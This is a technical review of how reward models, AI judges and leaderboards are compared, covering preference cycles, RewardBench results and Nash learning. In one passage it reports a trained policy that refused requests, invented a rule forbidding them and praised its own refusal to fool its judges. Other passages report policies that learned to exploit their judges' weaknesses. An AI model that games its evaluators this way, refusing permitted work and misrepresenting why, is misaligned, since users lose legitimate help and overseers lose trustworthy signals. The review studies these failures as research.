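In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against a single ranking. They analyzed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings to languages, language families, types of task and combinations of these, then searched 389 rankings for a small set that together describe most votes.

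A ranking covers a vote if, under that ranking, the winning model had a high enough chance of winning. With a threshold of 70%, the overall ranking covers only about 11% of votes. At a lower threshold, it covers 21%, while a portfolio of five rankings covers more than 96%. By one estimate, a portfolio of six chat models serves twice as many votes as the top six models in the overall ranking.

The difference between 21% and 96% exaggerates the benefit, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicts it. Even if everyone voted by flipping a coin, a ranking with large gaps between the scores and the same ranking reversed would together cover every vote, because one of the two would predict whichever model won. The paper also measures coverage on the same votes it used to fit the rankings. A fairer test would choose one ranking for each user before the vote, for example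 based on the language of the prompt, and check its predictions on new votes.

Moondra and colleagues also calculate that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each of these votes another voter chose the opposite winner for the same pair of models. This doesn't necessarily mean that users have different preferences. If every pair split 64% to 36%, 72% of the votes would cancel, and similar models could easily produce that split even if all users had the same preferences and their votes differed only by chance.

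The evidence that languages differ is stronger, but small samples affect it too. Rankings for individual languages predicted their own votes much more sharply than the overall ranking did, whereas rankings for types of task were hardly better. Random groups of votes also produced much smaller differences between models' scores than language groups did. But the paper fits rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, and connecting all 52 models takes at least 51. Among Italian prompts for creative writing, one of the Llama 4 models beat GPT-4.1 Mini, and o3 beat an experimental Nova model. No votes connected these two pairs, but the fit still ranked all four models. A ranking fitted to so few votes can predict them sharply simply because it overfits them.

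### When one ranking is enough

The small cyclic part is compatible with the differences between groups. Haghtalab and colleagues' first population, for example, has no cycle but contains two groups with opposite preferences. A developer who has to pick one chat model for everyone and cares only about its overall win rate would lose little by using a single Arena ranking, because the pooled votes have a clear winner and more flexible statistical models hardly improve the predictions.

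A developer who can offer several models, or who wants to protect a particular group, needs more than the pooled ranking. The best practical evidence for this is the improvement for the worst-off group on new votes. The evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests, because the studies of robust lotteries, pluralistic rankings and portfolios all use the same public release of Arena votes from April to July 2025. None can follow individual users across many votes, so they can't separate lasting differences between people from differences between their prompts.

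### From chat models to overseers

Arena contests resemble contests between policies trained with different overseers, since in both cases someone compares answers from two language models. The same tests and lotteries therefore apply. Pooling prompts also causes the same problem, because an overseer that wins on all the prompts combined may lose on the prompts from one language or one kind of task.

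Pooling over prompts can also change what judges appear to prefer. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to choose among three answers, two from related chat models and one from an unrelated model. When the choices were pooled over 200 prompts, a near-copy took votes mainly from its relative, shifting the log-odds in the unrelated model's favor by 0.10. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, and the true shift could be zero. Part of the pooled effect probably arises because related models do well on the same prompts.

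The finding about near-copies matters when comparing overseers by the policies they train, because two policies that start from the same language model are likely to be near-copies. Their results against other models may therefore understate how often one beats the other. Comparing the two policies directly avoids this problem. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 decisive votes between two related models gave their win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes were collected.

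It is less clear whether near-copies distort the training of reward models. A reward model scores individual answers to a prompt, while an Arena score rates a language model across all prompts. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for two answers from the same policy, but didn't find the effect in the training portion alone.

The measured cyclic share doesn't apply directly to overseers, because it depends on how far apart the competitors' scores are. If all the score differences halved and the cyclic part of the log-odds stayed the same, a share of 2% would rise to about 7.5%. Arena includes models of very different quality, whereas a developer usually chooses among a few good overseers. The rate of cycles also depends on how the competitors are compared, since reward models can form cycles on contested cases but not on a shared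 test.

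## Reward models tested against one another and by the policies they train

No published study appears to have tested for a cycle among reward models, let alone found a statistically reliable one. But researchers have tested reward models against each other on contested cases and trained policies with them, and both kinds of comparison could produce cycles. The results often contradict the models' ranking by accuracy on a shared test.

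### A tournament on contested cases

Luo and colleagues call their method the Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition. It has six steps:

1. Collect prompts from six public benchmarks and rewrite them into new, harder versions, so that the reward models are less likely to have seen them in training.
2. Draw 1,000 prompts and collect five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models.
3. Have all ten reward models score every answer, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
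4. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, pick the ten pairs of answers on which their score differences are furthest apart. This gives 450 cases.
5. Ask the reference evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4, which answer is better. A reward model wins a case if it agrees with Claude and its opponent doesn't.
6. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the wins.

The table shows the seven contestants that also appear among the top results on RewardBench 2, the benchmark of Malik and colleagues:

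| Reward model | Place in the competition | Agreement with Claude | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

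Across all ten models, the agreement rates average 50%, because in almost every case one reward model is right and the other is wrong. A rate of 24.9% therefore means that when the model disagreed most strongly with a rival, the rival was usually right, not that the model is usually wrong in general. For these seven models, the rank correlation between the competition and the benchmark is −0.32. Seven models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the benchmark clearly did not predict the competition results.

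The three Skywork V2 models all finished in the bottom four, but they belong to one series, so their failures may not be independent. Luo and colleagues list a preference for short answers among the faults they found, and in one of their examples a Skywork model picks the shorter answer while Claude picks the fuller one. If all three Skywork models share this preference, it could explain much of the drop.

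Claude's quirks probably don't explain it. Three researchers judged 200 of the contested cases, and their majority verdict matched Claude's in 94.5% of them. Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus, matched Claude in at least 95%. The rescaling in step 3 is a weaker part of the method, because one extreme score stretches a reward model's range and squeezes its other scores together. The largest gaps then come from cases where its opponent is most confident, which gives the opponent an advantage.

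Luo and colleagues also published a heat map of the win rates for all 45 pairs. They describe a clear hierarchy but report no test for cycles. They treat the close match between the Bradley-Terry scores and the agreement rates as a sign that the ranking is reliable, but fitting the Bradley-Terry model would produce this match even if the results were cyclic.

With ten cases per pair, the heat map can show only large differences. If two reward models were equally good, a given one would still win at least 8 of the 10 cases 5.5% of the time. The models in fourth, fifth and sixth place have fitted scores of 0.07, 0.00 and −0.19. Even if those scores were exactly right, the three would appear to form a cycle about 22% of the time with ten cases per pair, leaving ties aside. The published rates may be based on more than ten cases per pair, since 74.8% isn't a possible result from 90 cases (67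 correct is 74.4% and 68 is 75.6%).

A cycle is less likely at the top of the table. If the agreement rate is close to the average win rate, the winner lost to at most one rival, because two losses would have capped its average at 89%. Even with one loss, it would have had to win about 97% of its cases against the other eight. So this contest probably had a Condorcet winner.

The ranking also barely changed over five runs with new prompts and answers, while rankings from randomly chosen cases varied much more. Luck therefore isn't the main explanation for the order. Cycles are still possible, because a cycle caused by choosing different cases for each pair would recur in every run.

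Contested cases can improve a reward model as well as test it. After Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of these cases, its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9, but it got worse at spotting off-topic answers.

### A cycle in published benchmark scores

The final scores on RewardBench 2 can't form a cycle, but the domain scores of Malik and colleagues do contain one if the winner of each pair is the overseer that leads in more domains:

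| | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Opus beats the Skywork model in four of the six domains, the Skywork model beats Sonnet in four, and Sonnet beats Opus in four. Opus and Sonnet are judges, and the Skywork model is a reward model.

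The statistical evidence for this cycle is weak. Sonnet leads Opus in math by 0.1 points on 183 prompts, which is less than one prompt. The Skywork model leads Sonnet in factuality by 0.4 points on 475 prompts, or about two prompts. Reversing either lead would turn a win by four domains to two into a tie. The cycle also doesn't affect which overseer wins, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats each of the other 20 overseers in the table of top results by number of domains won. The 15 reward models in that table form no cycle among themselves.

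*Beyond Arrow* looked for similar cycles among language models, using their results on a large exam. It compared each pair of models by majority vote across three measures, such as accuracy, running time and answer length, and concluded that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency are combined. But it counted an exam subject as cyclic if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models, so each subject had many chances to qualify.

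### Picking answers and training policies

A reward model's accuracy is a better predictor of how well it picks answers than of how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and performance in best-of-16 sampling, using one language model's answers to prompts from seven benchmarks.

For the training test, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60. A reward model was much less useful if it had a different base model from the policy or had learned from a different set of prompts. They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

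Other tests may predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

Part of the difference is that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, so two reward models with the same accuracy can train very different policies.

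An example in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* shows how large the effect can be. A policy starts out giving a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Suppose the KL penalty has a weight of 1 and training runs until the policy stops changing:

| Scores for the slanted and neutral answers | Chance of the neutral answer | Average value to the user |
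|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the user's true values) | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 and 3 (exaggerated) | 69% | 1.69 |

Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the exaggerated one trains a better policy because it counteracts the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward where it started. The paper proves that if scores must stay between 0 and some maximum, the best reward model gives the maximum to every answer above a certain value and 0 to every answer below it. This reward model can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, so it would do badly on many accuracy tests. In practice, larger score gaps also make the reward model's mistakes easier for the policy to exploit, so the scores need a limit.

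### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Time is another constraint, since developers rarely train until the policy stops changing. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. If $V$ is the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the starting policy writes, averaged over the training prompts, the limit grows in proportion to

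$$V^{-1/3}$$

Dividing the variance by eight, for example, doubles the minimum time. Accuracy doesn't appear in this limit.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a policy based on the language model Pythia 2.8B. Their reference evaluator was ArmoRM, a public reward model. They trained several reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different proportions of answers from the policy and from other models. They also built one with perfect accuracy and little variance, by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order:

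| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Even when measured by ArmoRM's scores, the compressed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect reward model also worked better than ArmoRM. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed. After one epoch, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from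 only a handful of reward models, including one built to demonstrate the effect.

"Perfect accuracy" here means only perfect agreement with ArmoRM. In the competition on contested cases, ArmoRM finished fifth of ten and agreed with Claude 48.3% of the time.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. If one reward model gives a high score only to an excellent answer X, and another only to an excellent answer Y, a policy that sometimes writes X but almost never Y will learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes Y but almost never X. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies. The reward model that produced the largest improvement varied with the policy. The one with the lowest accuracy on an older benchmark gave the highest reward variance for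 every policy, but it was too inaccurate for this to help.

A developer should compare all candidates on the same policy, the one they will train. If A and B train one policy, B and C another, and C and A a third, the results could form a cycle simply because each pair was tested on a different policy.

### Errors that speed up training

Some mistakes by a reward model can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes a simplified form of training in which each answer has its own adjustable weight. The weight grows at a rate of

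$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (reward 1) 0.1% of the time, a mediocre answer (reward 0.8) 10% of the time, and bad answers (reward −1) the rest of the time. The average reward is about −0.82, so the mediocre answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.162 and the excellent answer's at 0.0018. Because the mediocre answer gains almost 90 times as fast, the policy can spend a very long time writing little else. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer gains weight, and the policy moves toward it directly.

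Some reward model errors make little difference, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes. Harmful errors include high scores for bad answers. They also include middling scores for bad answers the policy writes often, because the policy can get stuck writing them.

The paper uses this theory to adjust the usual accuracy measure. When a reward model ranks worse answers above a better one, the adjusted measure does not count it as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. The paper compared this measure with the results of training four small policies with 13 reward models each. It usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So even a measure that takes the policy into account gives a developer little idea of which reward model will train that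 policy best.

### Equal accuracy and opposite results

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can also train very different policies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3 14B, to train copies of the same Qwen3 8B policy. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Both policies' rewards rose steadily during training, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

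Lai and colleagues suggest that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by citing an answer's bullet points when the answer was better because of its empathy. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to add bullet points rather than show empathy.

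A stricter score that requires both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' results, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. But the comparison covers just seven judges, and much of the gap comes from the collapse. Without RRM-32B, the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but much less.

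### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a broader reversal. The study compared reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, with answer-only judges at picking the better of two short stories.

Their reference evaluator was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (32B), trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It predicted correctly for about 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used each judge to train a policy. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and training made stories like the winner more probable. The reference evaluator then compared stories from different stages of training, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings with a Bradley-Terry fit.

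Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Yet answer-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of the eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
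| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals account for the limited number of comparisons but not for variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run per kind of judge.

In a separate set of ratings, where both policy and judge had 4B parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. The second policy's rating then fell to 501 by step 460, even as its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971. It had learned to score well with its judge in ways that the reference evaluator rated poorly. More training of the judge didn't necessarily help. In another experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

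All of these results depend on one learned reference evaluator, which was an answer-only Qwen3 model. The gap between 961 and 803 implies that the evaluator would prefer the answer-only judge's policy about 71% of the time. When Raychev and colleagues showed a different judge stories from the two policies at their peaks, it preferred the answer-only judge's policy in only 17 of 40 comparisons. With 14B judges the result was 25 of 40, and the combined total of 42 out of 80 is inconclusive. High ratings also didn't guarantee good writing. At its peak, the 4B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line.

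Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained policies on general requests and used gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, as the reference evaluator. Its scores eventually fell for policies trained with answer-only judges but kept rising for those trained with reasoning judges.

But the better ratings came from deception. In more than 100 answers that the researchers read from one of these policies, it consistently refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark, which chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The reference evaluator still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against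 it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference evaluator's reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies declined just as they did with answer-only judges. For 4B judges, skipping the imitation stage lowered agreement with the reference evaluator only from 85.9 to 85.1, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

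In both studies, the judges that did best were trained most like the reference evaluator. An answer-only evaluator gave higher scores to policies trained with answer-only judges, and a reasoning evaluator gave higher scores to policies trained with judges that had copied its reasoning. Such a judge may share the evaluator's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one can exploit both. The two studies also differ in other ways, including their tasks and training algorithms, so shared weaknesses are only a possible explanation. Still, the pattern suggests that a comparison of overseers needs a reference evaluator unrelated to any of them.

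### Reversals and cycles

In most of these findings, two measures rank the overseers in opposite orders. For example, a reasoning judge is more accurate than an answer-only judge, but the policy trained with it is rated lower. A developer can resolve this by deciding which measure matters more. A cycle, by contrast, needs at least three overseers and remains even after the developer has settled on a single way of comparing them.

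Reversals can still lead to cycles if a developer counts accuracy, best-of-N results and trained-policy results as three votes on which overseer is better. But most of the training studies give each overseer a single score, and a ranking by one score can't contain a cycle. The ratings of Raychev and colleagues come from head-to-head comparisons, which could contain cycles. Checking those stored comparisons would be an easy first test.

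### An experiment that could establish a cycle

A convincing test would need to compare policies, because a cycle on contested cases may come only from the choice of cases. It could work like this:

1. Run a small pilot with several reward models of similar quality, and pick the three that look most cyclic. Discard the pilot data afterward.
2. Use each of the three to train the same starting policy several times, with the same prompts, the same KL penalty and a length of training fixed in advance.
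3. Collect answers from every policy to one set of new prompts.
4. Ask people, or a reference evaluator unrelated to the three reward models, to compare the answers in both orders.
5. Estimate the three win rates, allowing for variation between training runs as well as between prompts, and check that all three are clearly above 50%.

If the true win rates are 55%, the last step needs about 960 independent comparisons per pair. Repeated training runs would take more compute. Suppose the win rate between two policies typically varies by 5 percentage points from one pair of runs to the next. An 80% chance of confirming all three leads would then take about ten runs per reward model, or 30 in total, even with unlimited prompts. One run by Liu and colleagues with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, so 30 such runs would use about 230,000 GPU-hours. A first attempt could use scoring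 models instead, which would need less compute.

If a cycle appeared, the next step would be to repeat the comparisons with a second reference evaluator and have people grade the answers on a meaningful scale. A cycle that persisted with both evaluators could still come from lopsided quality, as in the dice example, and the average grades might then give a clear winner.

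## Choosing one reward model, a mixture, or a judge that allows cycles

A developer whose overseers form a cycle can keep one reward model, mix several, switch to a judge that allows cycles, or use different overseers for different kinds of prompt. These options solve different problems. A judge that allows cycles can handle cyclic preferences over answers, but the developer still has to choose a judge, and several such judges can also beat one another in a cycle.

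### One reward model

Keeping one reward model is usually cheapest because the developer trains and serves only one policy. A selection rule that gives each candidate a single number cannot produce a cycle. Which number to use depends on what the reward model is for.

For best-of-N sampling, the developer can have people grade the answers that each reward model picks, using the same policy and the same N that users will get. With an N of 16 and 500 prompts, the policy writes 8,000 answers, and all the reward models can choose from that same set. With three reward models, people need to grade at most 1,500 answers.

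For reinforcement learning, the developer should train a policy with each candidate, because accuracy predicts training results poorly. The runs must start from the policy that the developer will actually train and last long enough to show whether the gains reverse, as they sometimes did for the imperfect reward models that Razin and colleagues tested. This requires at least one training run per candidate, and several if results vary between runs.

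Monitoring means checking a policy's answers and sending the suspicious ones to people. A monitor needs a threshold, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. The training compares answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2 may mean an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. The developer has to set the threshold using answers that people have labeled. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are bad and two monitors give these results:

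| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Answers people must review | 585 | 169 |

A catches 20 more bad answers than B but requires 416 more reviews. A is therefore better if catching one more bad answer is worth doing more than about 21 extra reviews. A monitor should also differ from the reward model that trained the policy, because the policy may have learned to exploit that reward model's mistakes.

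Head-to-head contests are still useful when nobody can put quality on a meaningful scale. A Condorcet winner settles the choice if the contests compare trained policies on realistic prompts, its leads are too large to be luck, and it is good enough to use. Winning every contest isn't enough if rare failures are very harmful, as in Yu's example of the risky option.

### Three ways to mix reward models

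If there is no Condorcet winner, the developer can compute a maximal lottery, but its guarantee applies only to the kind of contest used to build its margin matrix. In the earlier example with three kinds of contested case, reward model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A in every case. The maximal lottery gives each model a third of the weight and ties with all three. But on a shared test, the lottery averages 67% accuracy, while A alone scores 80%.

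Now suppose the matrix records how often policies trained with A, B and C beat one another. The developer could combine the reward models in three ways, and only one keeps the lottery's guarantee.

Averaging the scores creates a new reward model, whose policy isn't in the matrix. It may behave unlike any of the original policies:

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
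| Reward model 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

With enough training, a policy trained on reward model 1 writes X, one trained on reward model 2 writes Y, and one trained on their average writes M. Averaging helps if M is a sensible compromise and hurts if M is a vague answer that both reward models overrate. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling reward model 1's scores would give X the highest average score, even though neither reward model's ranking would change.

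Drawing a reward model at random for each comparison can create cyclic preferences over answers, even if each reward model is consistent. If three reward models rank three answers the way Condorcet's voters ranked their candidates, a randomly drawn model scores each answer above the next in the cycle with a probability of two-thirds. If the developer instead draws a reward model for each training batch and uses its scores directly, the effect over many batches is close to averaging the models' scores.

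Drawing one of the separately trained policies to answer each prompt keeps the guarantee. In the dice example, each policy beat the next 56% of the time. A mixture that uses each policy a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons with any of them. The guarantee holds only on average, for the same mix of prompts and reference evaluator, and only against the policies in the matrix. The developer has to train, store and check every policy in the mixture, although only one answers each prompt.

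| Method | Can create cycles over answers | Keeps the guarantee from policy win rates | Policies to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | no | no | one |
| Draw a reward model for each comparison | yes | no | one |
| Draw one of the trained policies | not applicable | yes | one per reward model |

A developer could also train one policy to imitate the mixture, which would be cheaper to serve. The guarantee would then hold only to the extent that the policy imitates the mixture accurately.

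### Ensembles and shared errors

Developers more often combine reward models to cancel out their errors, whether or not there is a cycle. How well this works depends on how similar the errors are. If $n$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

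Averaging ten reward models with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 45%, about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation can't reduce it by more than 50%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which ensembles often limited overoptimization, where a policy's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. Ensembles worked best when their members differed before being trained as reward models. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the members share, and neither disagreement between members nor contests between reward models can reveal them.

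Weak members can also make an ensemble worse than its best member. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ten judges with human experts. One task was to grade whether an answer was supported by the documents a model had retrieved. The average of all ten judges had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the experts' grades, while the best single judge had 0.63 with a tenth as many judge calls. Weighting the ten judges by a regression on human grades raised the correlation to 0.65.

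### Nash learning from human feedback

An average of scores can't represent cyclic preferences over answers. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, works directly from pairwise preferences. A judge reads two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other player's. The equilibrium policy wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

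For a single prompt, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery over answers, not over reward models. It doesn't show which judge should supply the preferences.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people. Type 1 always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 always prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and type 3 always prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Everyone is indifferent between the other pairs. The next table shows what happens when the share of type 1 changes slightly and the other two types remain equally common:

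| Share of type 1 | Policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores | Equilibrium policy (answers 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | always answer 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 34% | always answer 2 | 33%, 33%, 34% |

The equilibrium barely changes because the cycle remains. In the earlier example with English and Spanish speakers, it jumped because the cycle disappeared.

In practice, the game includes a KL penalty for each player. The first player's payoff is

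$$\text{win rate of } \pi \text{ against } \pi' - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{start}) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \text{start})$$

where π and π′ are the two policies and "start" is the starting policy. The penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the judge is likely to be reliable. It also ensures that there is only one equilibrium.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a score. If a policy simply learns to beat its latest version, it can go around a cycle without settling. Many methods solve this by averaging all the past policies, which is expensive with large language models. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, whose opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. The current policy and the opponent each write an answer, and the judge's probability for the current policy's answer serves as the reward. In a simplified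 setting where every answer has its own adjustable probability, they prove that after $T$ steps the KL distance from the equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\lambda^2(T+1)}$$

Halving the KL penalty therefore quadruples the number of steps needed to reach the same bound. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

Munos and colleagues tested several versions of Nash-MD on text summaries, with PaLM 2 as the reference evaluator. The best version won 59.8% of its comparisons with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. It also beat the other 12 policies, which made it the Condorcet winner. They caution that this doesn't establish that Nash-MD is the better method, partly because the two policies learned from different models of human preference. A policy trained only to beat the fixed starting policy did so 94% of the time, but lost to the policy trained on the reward model 85% of the time.

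The published win rates also contain a cycle among three trained policies. The policy trained on the reward model beat a self-play policy 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat a policy averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat the one trained on the reward model 51.0% of the time. Such small leads could easily be due to chance, and the cycle doesn't involve the winner.

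Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that if one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium picks it as long as the judge gets the winner of every pair right, even if its estimated margins are wrong. If there is a cycle, however, the estimated margins affect the weights. In the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, for example, all three answers would get equal weights if the judge recorded only wins and losses.

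### Preference models with a cyclic part

A judge that reads answers in pairs is expensive to use on large groups. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge reads each pair in both orders. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reads each of the 16 answers only once. In its simplest version, it gives answer $i$ two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and calculates

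$$\text{log-odds of } i \text{ over } j = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

If $b$ is always 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the score. The model can also represent a cycle. For example, if three answers are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Swapping two answers reverses the sign of the log-odds without changing their size, so the model can't have position bias.

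The model got 100% of comparisons right on four datasets of artificial cycles, while Bradley-Terry reward models got between 50% and 63%. The test used new pairs from the training data, so it shows that the model can represent cycles but doesn't show that human preferences contain them.

Huang and colleagues point out that the simplest version can't represent a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. With three answers evenly spaced around a circle, a fourth answer's log-odds against them always add up to zero, so it can't beat all three. Using more numbers per answer helps, but for any fixed quantity there is some cycle for which the problem returns. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary score:

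$$\text{log-odds of } i \text{ over } j = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

The cyclic term $c_{ij}$ comes from a General Preference Model and has a limited size, so a large enough lead in $r$ outweighs it. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows the better of two sizes for the General Preference Model and the hybrid:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
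|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The hybrid's advantage is small and uncertain. With Llama, removing the limit on the length of the cyclic vectors in the larger hybrid raised its score from 70.67 to 71.25, above the best result for the full design. Huang and colleagues emphasize the hybrid's results on questions with several correct answers, but with Llama its lead over Bradley-Terry on those questions is equivalent to one case out of 102. The benchmark also tests whether models can separate correct answers from wrong ones, which doesn't require cyclic preferences, so even a clear improvement would be weak evidence that the cyclic term captures real cycles.

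The size of the cyclic term also does not measure how cyclic the preferences are, because the formula fully separates cycles from the ordinary ranking only if the cyclic vectors average zero. In one trained hybrid they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" term probably contained some of the ordinary ranking.

Results from trained policies have similar problems. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with Bradley-Terry reward models in all 12 comparisons, but their length-corrected win rates were lower in 10 of the 12. In one case, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry policy. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from longer answers.

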